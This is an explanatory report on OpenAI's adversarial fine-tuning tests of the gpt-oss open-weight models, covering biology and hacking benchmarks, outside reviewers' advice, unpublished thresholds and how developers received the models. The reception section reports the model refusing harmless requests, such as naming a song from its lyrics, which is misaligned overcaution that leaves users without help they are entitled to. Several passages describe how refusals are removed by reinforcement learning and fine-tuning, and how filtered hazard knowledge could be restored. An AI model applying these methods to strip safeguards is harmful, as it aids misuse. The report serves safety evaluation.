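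Nineteen scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience took the test. Their median score was 42%, and the expert baseline was 54%. The study describes the baseline as the 80th percentile, but the model card calls it a consensus score, so it is unclear how OpenAI calculated it.

All the models scored below the median expert. The retrained gpt-oss reached 28.2%, 11 points below o3 and almost 26 points below the expert baseline. OpenAI checked that gpt-oss never refused these questions, so its low score reflects a lack of ability.

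The biology training included the faulty procedures that OpenAI had created to improve this skill. It raised the score from 25.6% to 28.2%, or about three more correct answers out of 108. This gain is too small to rule out chance.

This result mattered more than the others because METR thought ProtocolQA might determine whether OpenAI rated a model as High. METR pointed out that o3, which it described as close to the High threshold, had already beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests but not on this one. METR asked for extra checks on ProtocolQA. An earlier version had overstated the models' performance, and OpenAI corrected the problems and reran all the models.

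TroubleshootingBench tests the same skill on unpublished procedures. Scientists submitted more than 100 of them, and OpenAI kept the best 52, with three questions for each. The errors involve practical details that written instructions often leave out, such as how a researcher breaks up a tissue sample.

The models and twelve experts with PhDs answered the same 52 questions, one about each procedure. OpenAI used the 80th percentile expert's score, 36.4%, as an indicative threshold. o3 scored 32.2%, and the retrained gpt-oss scored 25.7%.

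gpt-oss still did better than the other open models on this test, even before retraining. Wallace and colleagues found that both versions' leads were statistically significant. The original's lead over DeepSeek R1 was 4.6 points, which is worth only two or three questions on a test of this size.

The two procedure tests are the best evidence that gpt-oss was below High in biology, because a person who knows what to do but cannot tell why an experiment failed may never produce a working weapon. However, the High threshold concerns how much a model helps a novice, and a model that is worse than an expert can still do that.

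### SecureBio's outside tests

SecureBio ran four more tests with OpenAI:

- The Virology Capabilities Test asks about problems in virology experiments.
- The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers the knowledge needed to work with pathogens that experts selected.
- The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test has 200 questions on basic laboratory methods.
- World-Class Biology has 70 open-ended questions that only a small number of specialists could answer.

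| | Virology | Human pathogens | Molecular biology | World-class biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, refusals removed | 42.2 | 48.7 | 47.9 | 42.0 |
| Refusals removed, with browsing | 38.2 | 54.2 | 48.5 | 49.6 |
| Refusals removed, with browsing and biology training | 36.4 | 53.6 | 48.8 | 47.9 |
| o3, refusals removed, with browsing | – | 49.0 | 47.5 | 54.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 43.0 | 26.7 |
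| DeepSeek R1 with browsing | 44.8 | 50.6 | 44.3 | 43.1 |

The transcription has no virology score for o3. On the other three tests, the retrained gpt-oss averaged 50.1%, o3 averaged 50.4%, and R1 with browsing averaged 46.0%. These averages agree with Wallace and colleagues, who report that gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than R1 with browsing. But if the transcribed virology scores are correct, including them reduces gpt-oss's lead over R1 to about one point. This is the second mismatch between the transcription and the study's text.

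Specialised training gave gpt-oss no clear advantage on SecureBio's four tests. The version with browsing alone scored slightly higher on three of them. Web access made a larger difference, especially for R1, whose score on World-Class Biology rose by more than 16 points.

The study gives a human score for only one of the four tests, the virology test. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work, and 322 remained after review and testing. The virologists who then took the test answered only questions in areas where they said they were experts, but they averaged 22% on the full test.

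gpt-oss cannot process images, so the study used only the 101 questions without pictures. All the models scored well above 22%, although the human score includes the picture questions and is not a perfect comparison. The retrained gpt-oss did about six points worse than the version with only its refusals removed. That amounts to six questions and could be chance.

The model card also reports results on an older virology test of 350 questions, on which human experts averaged 40%. All the models beat that score too, and o3 scored highest.

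SecureBio's full assessment, which also included longer biological design tasks and manual attempts to obtain dangerous help, was less favourable to gpt-oss than the average suggests. According to OpenAI's model card, SecureBio found that the retrained model was generally better than R1 but worse than o3 in "overall reliability and depth".

Newer models score much higher on virology. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI's newer model scored about 54% on the Virology Capabilities Test, though it may not have taken the same text-only version.

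### How Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking changed the comparison

In the model card, OpenAI says gpt-oss would not significantly advance the level of open models because Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, the two models added late to the comparison, had already raised it.

The table shows the retrained gpt-oss's lead over R1, and its lead over the best open model once the two newer models were included. A minus sign means gpt-oss was behind.

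| Test | Lead over R1 | Lead over the best open model |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | −2.9 points | −5.3 points |
| Tacit knowledge | 7.0 points | 1.1 points |
| ProtocolQA | 4.4 points | 4.4 points |
| TroubleshootingBench | 7.3 points | 7.3 points |

Adding Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking to the comparison mattered most on tacit knowledge, where Kimi K2 nearly matched gpt-oss. On long-form questions, R1 already scored higher than gpt-oss, and Qwen 3 Thinking scored higher still. The two additions made no difference on the two procedure tests, because R1 remained the strongest of the three other open models on both.

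OpenAI's claim is therefore well supported for knowledge about biological threats but less well supported for troubleshooting. Models lagged furthest behind experts in troubleshooting, so even a modest advance there could help an attacker more than another correct answer on a knowledge test.

Wallace and colleagues also compared other open models with gpt-oss before biology training and without browsing, since the other models had neither. They found that on most tests at least one existing model scored at or near gpt-oss's level. The transcribed scores are broadly consistent with this. Other open models scored clearly higher on long-form questions and tacit knowledge, and R1 was within three points on ProtocolQA. gpt-oss had a statistically significant lead only on TroubleshootingBench.

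SecureBio ran its tests too early to include the two newer models, so OpenAI relied on its own follow-up tests to conclude that those models were competitive with the retrained gpt-oss.

### Did training on less biology text make a difference?

OpenAI had halved the biology data for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, so Wallace and colleagues had expected o4-mini to do better in biology. The two models performed about equally well, as they did on general tests such as GPQA and AIME. Halving the data did not make gpt-oss noticeably worse at biology, which is discouraging for the use of data reduction as a safeguard.

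The comparison covers only two models, and other differences between them may have hidden an effect. Halving a dataset is also a mild measure, because a model may still learn a fact from half as many documents. The result does not show whether OpenAI's separate filter for hazardous documents worked, and OpenAI has not said how much text that filter removed.

### Hacking challenges

OpenAI tested the cybersecurity version mainly on the professional capture-the-flag challenges. The model made 16 attempts at each challenge, and OpenAI reported pass@12, the share of challenges that a model would solve at least once in 12 attempts.

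The retrained model scored about three percentage points below o3 and slightly above gpt-oss before retraining, though the latter difference was within the margin of error. In the model card, OpenAI calls the results comparable to o3's, while Wallace and colleagues stress that every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. Both descriptions are reasonable because the gap is small and the margins of error on some of these tests were several points wide.

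OpenAI did not report the retrained model's scores on easier challenges because the model had trained on them. The ordinary gpt-oss-120b came second to o3 on the college-level challenges.

Retraining had helped in biology by removing refusals and improving the model's use of a browser. These changes didn't help much in cybersecurity, because gpt-oss had never refused those tasks and rarely benefited from the web. Even after training with a browser, it did not try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and browsing produced information that helped it make progress in only 4%.

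Most of the model's failures came from wasting time on slow commands, making mistakes with its tools, abandoning promising approaches too early, or giving up and guessing, and had little to do with hacking knowledge. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on these general skills, so Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that a few hundred hacking exercises added little. None of the other methods they tried improved its score by more than four points or brought it level with o3.

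### Simulated network attacks

OpenAI considered an online shop the hardest of the five simulated networks. The model had to exploit a weakness in the website's database there, find and reuse leaked passwords, and move from one computer to another.

OpenAI ran 30 trials of each exercise, and every model, including o3, scored zero without help. Wallace and colleagues imply that models had some success when OpenAI gave them a rough plan, but the model card reports that no model solved any exercise even then. The different versions of gpt-oss might explain part of the discrepancy.

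These results are good evidence that gpt-oss could not carry out a complete attack by itself, at least with the simple tools that OpenAI provided. They do not show whether it was better or worse than o3, because every model failed the test.

Later models have passed similar tests. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 became the second model, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, to complete a complex simulated attack on a company network with no active defences. The UK's AI Security Institute, which ran the test, thought such abilities were increasingly a by-product of general progress in autonomy and programming. That fits Wallace and colleagues' finding that gpt-oss was held back mostly by weak general skills.

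Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed seven of 11 long attack scenarios and found and exploited serious, previously unknown flaws in several real systems. The tests differ from OpenAI's, so the scores are not directly comparable, but gpt-oss's failure in 2025 does not show what current models can do.

### How much would repeated attempts help?

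An attacker does not have to succeed the first time. Wallace and colleagues therefore estimated how many attempts gpt-oss would need to solve 75% of the professional challenges, using this formula:

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^*α*)

Here *k* is the number of attempts, *p* is the chance of success on one attempt, and *α* (alpha) describes how much further attempts help. The attempts are independent, like rolls of a die, if *α* is 1, and related if it is smaller. A model that misinterprets a challenge is likely to do so again, so a second attempt helps less than an independent one would.

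The term *k*^*α* can be read as the number of independent attempts that *k* related ones are worth. The study does not give its values for *p* and *α*, but *p* = 0.21 and *α* = 0.3 reproduce its estimate and make a useful illustration. For 12 attempts, the calculation is:

1. 12^0.3 is about 2.1, so 12 related attempts are worth about two independent ones.
2. The chance of failing once is 1 − 0.21 = 0.79.
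3. The chance of failing throughout is 0.79^2.1, or about 0.61.
4. The chance of at least one success is therefore about 39%.

| Attempts | Equivalent independent attempts | Solved with *α* = 0.3 | Solved if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 21% | 21% |
| 12 | 2.1 | 39% | 94% |
| 37 | 3.0 | 50% | over 99% |
| 367 | 5.9 | 75% | over 99% |

With these values, the study estimates that reaching 75% takes 367 attempts. Six would be enough if the attempts were independent, so assuming independence would make repeated attempts look much more effective than they probably are.

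The study is inconsistent about the target. Its text gives 367 attempts as the number needed to reach 75%, but according to a chart caption, professional human level is 50% and would take hundreds of attempts to reach. On the illustrative curve, 50% takes only about 37 attempts. An attacker could make 37 attempts far more easily than hundreds, so the difference matters if 50% is the better measure of professional skill.

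Wallace and colleagues call the estimate naive. The formula assumes that the model would eventually solve every challenge, though it may never be able to solve some of them. If the estimate is based on the 16 attempts per challenge reported in the model card, it also extrapolates to more than 20 times as many attempts as OpenAI observed.

Needing hundreds of attempts would hinder an attack on a live system far more than it would hinder a well-funded search for flaws in a private copy of open-source software, where nobody would see the failed attempts.

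### OpenAI's two conclusions

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, even after OpenAI fine-tuned it extensively with its own training methods. For biology, the model card cites poor performance on complex laboratory procedures and an inability to process images. In cybersecurity, gpt-oss scored below o3 on the professional challenges and failed every network exercise.

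OpenAI also concluded that the release was unlikely to significantly advance open models' biological capabilities. Wallace and colleagues were more cautious. They accepted that gpt-oss might add a small amount of new capability in biology and warned that their measurements of the added risk were noisy.

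## Did the tests justify the release, according to outside reviewers and safety researchers?

Most of the safety researchers who commented on OpenAI's tests praised the company for running them, but they disagreed about whether it should have released the models. The tests are good evidence that gpt-oss-120b added little to the biological danger from existing open models. They are weaker evidence that the model stayed below High capability, because OpenAI has not published the scores that would count as High. Outside experts advised OpenAI on its methods before the release. METR, the only one whose own account is public, did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights.

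### What the outside reviewers saw

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang to review how it simulated an attacker. Kang, a computer scientist, has co-written several papers on AI agents that exploit software flaws. OpenAI says it gave the reviewers an early draft of the study, unpublished details of the training data and testing tools, and an hour to question the researchers. The draft covered o4-mini, so OpenAI could still change the method for gpt-oss.

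METR says it intentionally kept its review narrow. OpenAI wanted recommendations that were relevant to catastrophic risk and would either bring out more of the model's dangerous abilities or add a test. The 14-business-day limit ruled out slower work, almost certainly including a laboratory trial with human novices. An earlier version of OpenAI's guidelines had also invited ideas for safeguards. METR suggested one, which it considered a low priority, and OpenAI did not adopt it.

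METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. It says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but it removed one passage at OpenAI's request. In that passage, METR mentioned differences between the published study and the earlier draft while discussing whether OpenAI had made its thresholds clear. OpenAI considers its drafts confidential, so readers don't know what those differences were.

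### How much of the advice OpenAI took

OpenAI and METR count the recommendations differently:

| | Recommendations | Acted on | Urgent | Urgent and acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reviewers, according to OpenAI | 22 | 11 | 12 | 9 |
| METR's recommendations, according to METR | 17 | 8 | 6 | 5 |

METR says that OpenAI counted nine of METR's 17 recommendations as implemented, while METR counted eight. The extra one is probably METR's request for clear criteria for High capability, which OpenAI lists as implemented but METR considers only partly addressed.

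The counts of urgent items also seem inconsistent. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations, the other reviewers made only five, yet six of the 12 urgent items would have to be theirs, since METR made the other six. Perhaps some recommendations overlapped and the reviewers rated their urgency differently.

METR found that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six urgent recommendations, a better record than it had on the recommendations overall. OpenAI was least willing to add tests, and adopted only two of the six that METR proposed.

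The main changes were the extra training on faulty laboratory procedures, the corrected version of ProtocolQA and the new TroubleshootingBench. METR also asked OpenAI to separate failures caused by refusals from those caused by lack of ability. That separation let readers see how much of the model's gain in biology came from greater ability rather than greater willingness to answer. OpenAI also specified the resources of its hypothetical attacker but postponed estimating the attack's cost.

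OpenAI rejected three urgent recommendations. These probably came from SecureBio or Kang, since METR was at least partly satisfied on all of its own.

One suggestion was to let the model make several attempts in every test and keep the best. OpenAI had done this in some experiments and expected little gain from extending it to the rest. Another suggestion was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for High because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying that it measured something the other tests missed. This was sensible because ProtocolQA was the hardest of the original tests for models to pass, and dropping it could have made the assessment less informative.

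The third concerned an attacker who puts most questions to a stronger hosted model and turns to an open one only when the hosted model refuses. The reviewer wanted OpenAI to estimate how well the two models would do together. OpenAI replied that the estimate would reveal little about real attacks, because most of its test questions were harmless and hosted models rarely refused them. That is a fair point about the tests, but it leaves a plausible kind of attack unmeasured.

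### The unpublished thresholds

When METR asked what results would lead OpenAI to rate a model High, OpenAI first said that it decided through a "holistic process" that also considers threat models and safeguards. This is consistent with the Preparedness Framework, which allows for judgement as well as test scores. When METR raised the matter again after reading the published study, OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share the thresholds, explain why it chose them or say how it had registered them.

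Preregistration means writing down before an experiment what result would count as a pass or a failure. It stops researchers from changing the criteria after seeing the results, but outsiders can rely on it only if they can check the record. Ideally, METR would like developers to publish their thresholds and keep them the same for each new model. As a compromise, it suggested that developers could update their thresholds regularly, as long as they showed the new ones to the public or to outside reviewers before running the tests.

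OpenAI has published one partial threshold, the expert score it uses as an indicator on TroubleshootingBench. It has not explained how many tests a model must pass, or by how much. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI would have rated o3 as High if the model had also matched the experts on ProtocolQA, the one original biology test where it fell short.

Much of OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss depends on its comparison with o3. If o3 had already reached the High capability threshold, or was very close to it, a slightly weaker model is not necessarily safe.

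Anthropic, a rival AI company, was more cautious. In May 2025, a month after o3 came out, it said it could not rule out that its model Claude Opus 4 could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and use weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI defines High capability in biology in similar terms. Greenblatt (2025), in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, took Anthropic's statement as a reason to reconsider the dangers of open weights. Both companies could have been right, since they were judging different models, but the contrast shows how much a company's conclusion depends on where it sets the threshold and what it does when it is unsure.

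OpenAI has not explained why it keeps the thresholds secret. Developers have good reason to withhold some details of biological tests, since the questions or model answers might help an attacker. Publishing a threshold would reveal much less, so that reason does not justify keeping the thresholds secret.

### Were the comparisons with other open models fair?

OpenAI retrained gpt-oss but not its open rivals. Wallace and colleagues reply that this mostly favoured gpt-oss, so a rival that still outperformed it really was more capable.

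This is a good answer for the tests on which a rival matched or beat gpt-oss, but not for TroubleshootingBench, where gpt-oss led the other open models even before retraining. OpenAI said that the software used to give R1 a browser had also introduced some uncertainty into the comparison with that model.

In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, doubted that the advance was small. He thought one of OpenAI's biology charts showed a potentially substantial jump over other open models, although the jump was smaller on other tests. He also noted that gpt-oss is cheaper and easier to run because it is much smaller than rivals such as Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters.

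Wallace and colleagues accept that test scores leave out differences such as how easy a model is to run and fine-tune and how often it invents facts. The ease of running and fine-tuning gpt-oss makes it more useful to an attacker than its scores suggest, while its poor record on factual questions makes it less useful.

OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with whichever open model did best on each test, and no single model was best on all of them. This standard is reasonable because an attacker can download several models and use each for what it does well. However, it does not account for the convenience of having one model that does well on every test.

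The objection is strongest in cybersecurity, where OpenAI compared gpt-oss only with its own models. Mowshowitz wrote that OpenAI had cited Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 as comparable in this area too, but the model card contains no such comparison.

### Could an attacker have done better than OpenAI?

Wallace and colleagues say they may not have found the model's full abilities, because their training sets were small and their tools were basic. OpenAI's model card similarly describes the hacking scores as probable lower bounds. These limits are hard to reconcile with the phrase "worst-case" in the study's title, because an unsuccessful attack does not prove that nobody else would succeed.

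OpenAI's best reply is that it used stronger methods than most attackers could use. Independent research supports its choice of reinforcement learning. *Token Buncher* (2025), a study of how to defend models against harmful retraining, compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning made the models more willing to answer malicious requests and did less damage to their general abilities.

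In supervised fine-tuning, large adjustments at each training step removed the models' safeguards more effectively than small ones but badly damaged the models' abilities. Even with very small adjustments, supervised fine-tuning removed safeguards less effectively and preserved less ability than reinforcement learning did.

This is good evidence that OpenAI chose an effective way to remove refusals, but weaker evidence that its specialised training in biology was as good as it could have been. Casper and colleagues point out that the results of an attack depend heavily on the training data and settings such as the number of steps. One reviewer had raised a related concern, and OpenAI said it consulted its own researchers on the best settings and changed some of them.

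A more specific objection is that OpenAI did not try to restore the hazardous knowledge it had filtered out before training. Wallace and colleagues agree that restoring it might have produced further gains.

Casper and colleagues treat the similar biology scores of gpt-oss and o4-mini as a failure of filtering, and contrast them with experiments in which filtering worked. In one, led by their co-author Kyle O'Brien, filtering greatly reduced a model's knowledge of biological threats. But the comparison with o4-mini tested only the halving of biology text, not the separate filter that removed hazardous documents. Restoring those documents would help an attacker little if the filter had little effect, but could make the model more dangerous than OpenAI's version if the filter worked well.

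OpenAI could have tested this by training gpt-oss on the documents it had removed, if it still had them. Similar concerns arise with models that work on biological sequences such as genomes. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) assumes an attacker who fine-tunes such a model on public biological data.

Web access makes the omission less serious. O'Brien's team found that a model with little knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer. OpenAI tested gpt-oss with a browser, so the model could look up some of what it had not learned. It is unclear whether looking up information is as useful as already knowing it. Human experts search their own fields better than beginners do, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of whether the same is true of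 large models.

### Do the tests measure real danger?

The High threshold in biology concerns how much a model helps a novice, but OpenAI's study had no novices use the model. Wallace and colleagues describe most of their tests as harmless stand-ins for important steps in causing harm. A more direct experiment would give the model to one group of novices and only ordinary tools to another, then compare how well they did safe laboratory work of similar difficulty.

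Wallace and colleagues argue that a poor score on their hacking tests strongly suggests that a model lacks important skills, although a good score would not prove High capability. This argument is persuasive for cybersecurity, where the tests required the model to carry out the attack itself, but less so for biology, where a person does the physical work and can combine imperfect advice with other sources.

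The tests could also exaggerate the danger. They are written questions, and a novice with perfect instructions may still lack the manual skill to follow them. gpt-oss may also be less useful in practice than its scores suggest. Mowshowitz quoted a user who thought that OpenAI had tuned the model for benchmarks and that it posed almost no risk because it was not very capable, though this is only one person's impression.

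### Was OpenAI too involved in judging its own release?

OpenAI designed the tests, ran most of them and decided what the results meant. Its Safety Advisory Group is internal, and the company had a commercial and political interest in releasing the models. The outside reviewers could recommend changes, but OpenAI chose which to adopt.

OpenAI disclosed how many recommendations it had rejected and explained why it turned down the three urgent ones. SecureBio assessed a retrained version of gpt-oss and found it less reliable than o3 overall. The study passed peer review for ICLR's 2026 conference, but peer reviewers judge whether research is worth publishing, not whether a company should release a product.

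Outside review would be stronger if auditors had the model itself. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) say in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that auditors of open-weight models need full access to the weights and internal states, because attackers will have it. METR's list of materials does not include the weights of any retrained model. The framework reserves the most intensive checks, including third-party audits, for models that exceed the best closed ones. gpt-oss did not exceed them, so a less demanding review was easier to defend.

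The release also lets anyone with enough skill and computing power retrain gpt-oss and check whether it becomes more dangerous than OpenAI reported. But if it does, OpenAI cannot withdraw the model.

### How safety researchers reacted

Steven Adler, who once led dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI according to his Lawfare profile, was among those who spoke well of the tests. In a post that Mowshowitz quoted, he praised OpenAI for fine-tuning the model, getting useful outside feedback and disclosing which advice it had followed. He did not always understand OpenAI's reasons but was glad it had explained them.

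Adler also complained that OpenAI had broken an earlier promise to test all its frontier models this rigorously, then quietly removed the promise a few weeks after he pointed this out. By his account, the gpt-oss tests were a partial return to an earlier standard.

David Manheim, who researches catastrophic risks, dislikes the release of frontier models' weights but thought OpenAI had acted "as responsibly as possible", which he called a very low bar. He doubted that gpt-oss would be much more useful to a bioterrorist than existing unmonitored models, but he believed those models could already enable bioterrorism.

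Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, was mostly satisfied with the biology tests, according to Mowshowitz. He still saw about a 25% chance that people would later judge gpt-oss-120b to have been High, but he thought releasing it would make people safer overall.

Mowshowitz approved of OpenAI's rule, which set both an absolute limit and a limit on how much the release could add, and applied them to a version of the model retrained for harm. His approval depended on whether OpenAI would have cancelled the release if the results had been worse, which nobody outside the company can know. He considered fine-tuning essential for testing open models and wanted developers to test closed models the same way.

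Despite this, he called the release a huge mistake. His main worry was distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. gpt-oss shows its full chain of thought, so he expected Chinese companies to learn from its reasoning and work out some of OpenAI's training methods. He acknowledged that this would matter less if the models were not good enough for people to want them. OpenAI's tests could not settle the question, because they measured only what an attacker could do with gpt-oss itself.

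The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes another risk that the tests did not cover. Attackers may be able to find weaknesses in closed models by experimenting on a similar open one, because the closed models' owners would notice or block many of those experiments. This could apply to gpt-oss, since OpenAI trained it with methods similar to those for its hosted reasoning models.

These reactions came from a few people who follow AI risk closely, so they do not show what the whole field thought. Not everyone in this group who supported the tests also supported the release.

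### Later use of the method

OpenAI had hoped that other developers would use its study as guidance. Thinking Machines took a similar approach, but such tests remained rare. Casper and colleagues warned in March 2026 that without common tests, developers could miss serious dangers or add safeguards that seemed effective only under weak attacks.

By November 2026, the Chinese developer Z.AI, which makes the GLM models, had endorsed testing for dangerous abilities after adversarial fine-tuning. In a framework written for Z.AI and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, Tse and colleagues call these tests a necessary step before releasing open weights. They also recommend comparing a release with existing models and tools, which they say most evaluations still do not do systematically.

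The framework goes further than OpenAI's study by covering attacks other than fine-tuning, such as merging models or editing their weights directly. It also recommends that developers repeat the affected tests after any significant change to the model's training, tools or release method. Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 followed another of the framework's recommendations, to widen access in stages. Z.AI first gave access to selected security partners, then offered broader access through an API, and published the weights only after completing its safety tests.

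Researchers are also developing shared testing tools such as *TamperBench* (2026), which systematically tests how well models' safety holds up under fine-tuning and other changes. Common tests would make developers' claims easier to compare, but Casper and colleagues found that no existing toolkit covered the full range of possible attacks.

### What the study can and cannot establish

The study supports the conclusion that an attacker with skills and resources like those OpenAI assumed, using similar methods, would probably not have made gpt-oss-120b more dangerous overall than o3. It also indicates that other open models could already give such an attacker most of the help with biology that gpt-oss-120b could, except possibly in troubleshooting laboratory procedures.

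The testing cannot establish how dangerous the model could become with better data, better tools or much more training. Outsiders also cannot tell from it whether the model was below High, or by how much. OpenAI could make that judgement easier to check by publishing its thresholds, but measuring how much the model helps novices would require a new experiment.

The study alone could not justify the release, because the decision also depended on the benefits of open weights and on risks such as distillation. Greenblatt favoured releasing the model even though he thought it might meet OpenAI's High threshold, while Mowshowitz approved of OpenAI's rule but opposed the release. Better tests might not have settled their disagreement.

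## How did developers and researchers receive and use the models?

Developers disagreed from the start about how useful the models were. They praised gpt-oss for its reasoning and its speed on modest computers, but many found it lacking in factual knowledge outside science and programming and too ready to refuse requests. Some poor early results came from companies that ran the models incorrectly, though the lack of factual knowledge was a flaw in the models themselves. The models became popular anyway. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) put their combined downloads at about 106 million by 23 May 2026.

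### Praise for speed and modest hardware

Simon Willison tried gpt-oss-20b on his Mac on launch day. In *OpenAI's new open weight (Apache 2) models are really good* (Willison, 2025), he reported that it used less than 12 GB of memory and that he had not expected such small open models to come close to OpenAI's paid ones. He also gave it his usual informal test, which is to write code that draws a pelican riding a bicycle. At the low reasoning level, gpt-oss-20b spent less than a tenth of a second reasoning and made a coding error that he had to fix. At the high level, it spent almost six minutes reasoning, and he doubted that any such drawing was worth the wait.

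The medium reasoning level suited Willison better. After reasoning for 11 seconds, the model wrote a playable version of Space Invaders. He had been more impressed by GLM 4.5 Air, a Chinese model, but it needed 47 GB of memory.

In his later notes, *7 posts tagged "gpt-oss"* (2025), Willison measured 82 tokens per second on a MacBook Pro, or roughly a page of text every eight seconds. Hosting companies were much faster. Cerebras, which makes its own chips, ran gpt-oss-120b for him at 2,000 to 4,000 tokens per second.

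Other developers had similar first impressions. Raschka, in *From GPT-2 to gpt-oss*, found the models quite capable and ran the smaller one comfortably on a Mac Mini. Drew Breunig (2025), in *Initial Thoughts on GPT-OSS*, expected gpt-oss to become his default local model. He builds software that splits a job into many small steps and argued that most of these steps, such as summarising an email, don't need a giant model.

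Opinions of the larger model's intelligence varied widely. Mowshowitz quoted the programmer Taelin, who tried several open models and found gpt-oss-120b definitely smarter than Kimi K2, R1 and Qwen 3. Mowshowitz also quoted Riccardo Spagni, who called gpt-oss "atrociously bad" compared with Kimi and Qwen models. People used the models for different tasks and on different hosts, so both accounts could be accurate.

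### Which complaints do measurements support?

The complaint about factual knowledge has the best support. In OpenAI's own test, gpt-oss-20b answered 6.7% of SimpleQA questions correctly. Phil111, a commenter quoted by Mowshowitz, pointed out that two models of about the same size, Google's Gemma 3 27B and Mistral Small 24B, scored between 10% and 12%. The commenter also claimed that gpt-oss-20b had about a tenth as much general knowledge as those models. The gap in scores is smaller, since gpt-oss-20b answered a little over half as many questions correctly.

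Measurements partly support the complaint about languages. The models did badly in some African languages on OpenAI's translated exams, but those exams are multiple-choice, so they don't show how well the models write in any language.

Weak writing is harder to measure. Breunig said gpt-oss was not the best writer, and another user found that the larger model tended to put equations into poems. In *GPT-OSS Provider Evaluation* (Liang, 2025), a human rater gave the larger model's timelines of AI history between 7.5 and 8 out of 10, but timelines need little style, so these scores are almost no evidence of how well it writes fiction or poetry.

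The evidence on refusals is mostly anecdotal, so it doesn't show how often gpt-oss turned down harmless requests. One user typed in lyrics from "Gangsta's Paradise" and could not get gpt-oss to name the song. It suggested other songs instead, apparently to avoid the copyrighted text. Mowshowitz thought some excess caution made sense for a model that attackers could probe freely.

Several critics also suspected that OpenAI had tuned the models for well-known tests. Results on Håvard Ihle's WeirdML, a less common benchmark built from unusual machine-learning tasks, provide some evidence against this. gpt-oss-120b scored about 40% and gpt-oss-20b about 36% on a good host, which placed both among the best models for their cost, though neither led the benchmark overall.

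### Did OpenAI rely on synthetic data?

gpt-oss was strong in mathematics and science but knew little about everyday subjects, so critics suspected that OpenAI had trained it on a great deal of synthetic data, which is text written by another AI model. One compared the models with Phi, a family of small Microsoft models known for being trained on such data. Another suggested that OpenAI had used synthetic data to avoid copyright problems.

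Outsiders cannot check this without the training data, and the pattern also has more ordinary explanations. One is OpenAI's focus on technical subjects, since a small model will learn less about films or sport if much of its training is on those subjects. Raschka suggested that heavy training on reasoning could also have caused some "general knowledge forgetting".

The commenter phil111, more cynically, suspected that OpenAI had deliberately removed popular knowledge to stop gpt-oss from competing with ChatGPT. The models' weakness would benefit OpenAI commercially, but nobody has produced evidence that the company planned it.

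### Why did the same weights score differently on different hosts?

Many developers tried gpt-oss through companies that host open models and charge for access. These companies download the same weights but choose their own hardware and software. ndurner reports in *OpenAI GPT-OSS open weights model released* that Romain Huet, OpenAI's head of developer experience, soon warned that performance and correctness varied between hosts.

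Artificial Analysis measured the differences between hosts by running gpt-oss-120b on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition 32 times on each host, at the high reasoning level, and taking the median score. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the first results and an update from 20 August.

| Host | First results | 20 August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
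| Cerebras, Deepinfra, Fireworks, Nebius, Novita, Together.ai | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Google Vertex | – | 83.3% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | – |

The best hosts got 28 of the 30 questions right, and Azure at first got 24. Lucas Pickup, who works on Azure at Microsoft, explained that its servers had been running an old version of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. That version ignored the reasoning setting, so every request ran at medium even when the customer asked for high. This fits OpenAI's results, in which gpt-oss-120b scored 80.0% at medium, the equivalent of 24 out of 30. After Microsoft updated the software, Azure's score rose to match the best.

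Willison thought a different factor, compression, helped to explain CompactifAI's low score. The company sells compressed versions of open models and advertises that they keep their original accuracy, but its version of gpt-oss-120b got only 11 questions right.

Amazon's lower scores remained unexplained. The blogger ndurner reported in *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies* that Amazon's service also trailed the best host by 6.3 percentage points on GPQA Diamond and 4.9 on IFBench, which tests how precisely a model follows instructions. Amazon's scores later improved.

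The harmony format created more opportunities for error. If a host's software misreads the model's request for a web search, for example, the search never happens and the model may guess. The customer sees only a bad answer and cannot easily tell whether the model or the host caused it.

Lambert and Brand (2025), in *Latest open artifacts (#15)*, also blamed early difficulties on the models' unusual 4-bit number format and complicated tool use, which offered several options for each kind of tool. Hosts therefore had more to implement correctly than with a simpler model. Lambert and Brand considered OpenAI ahead of other open-model developers in the complexity of the tools it supported.

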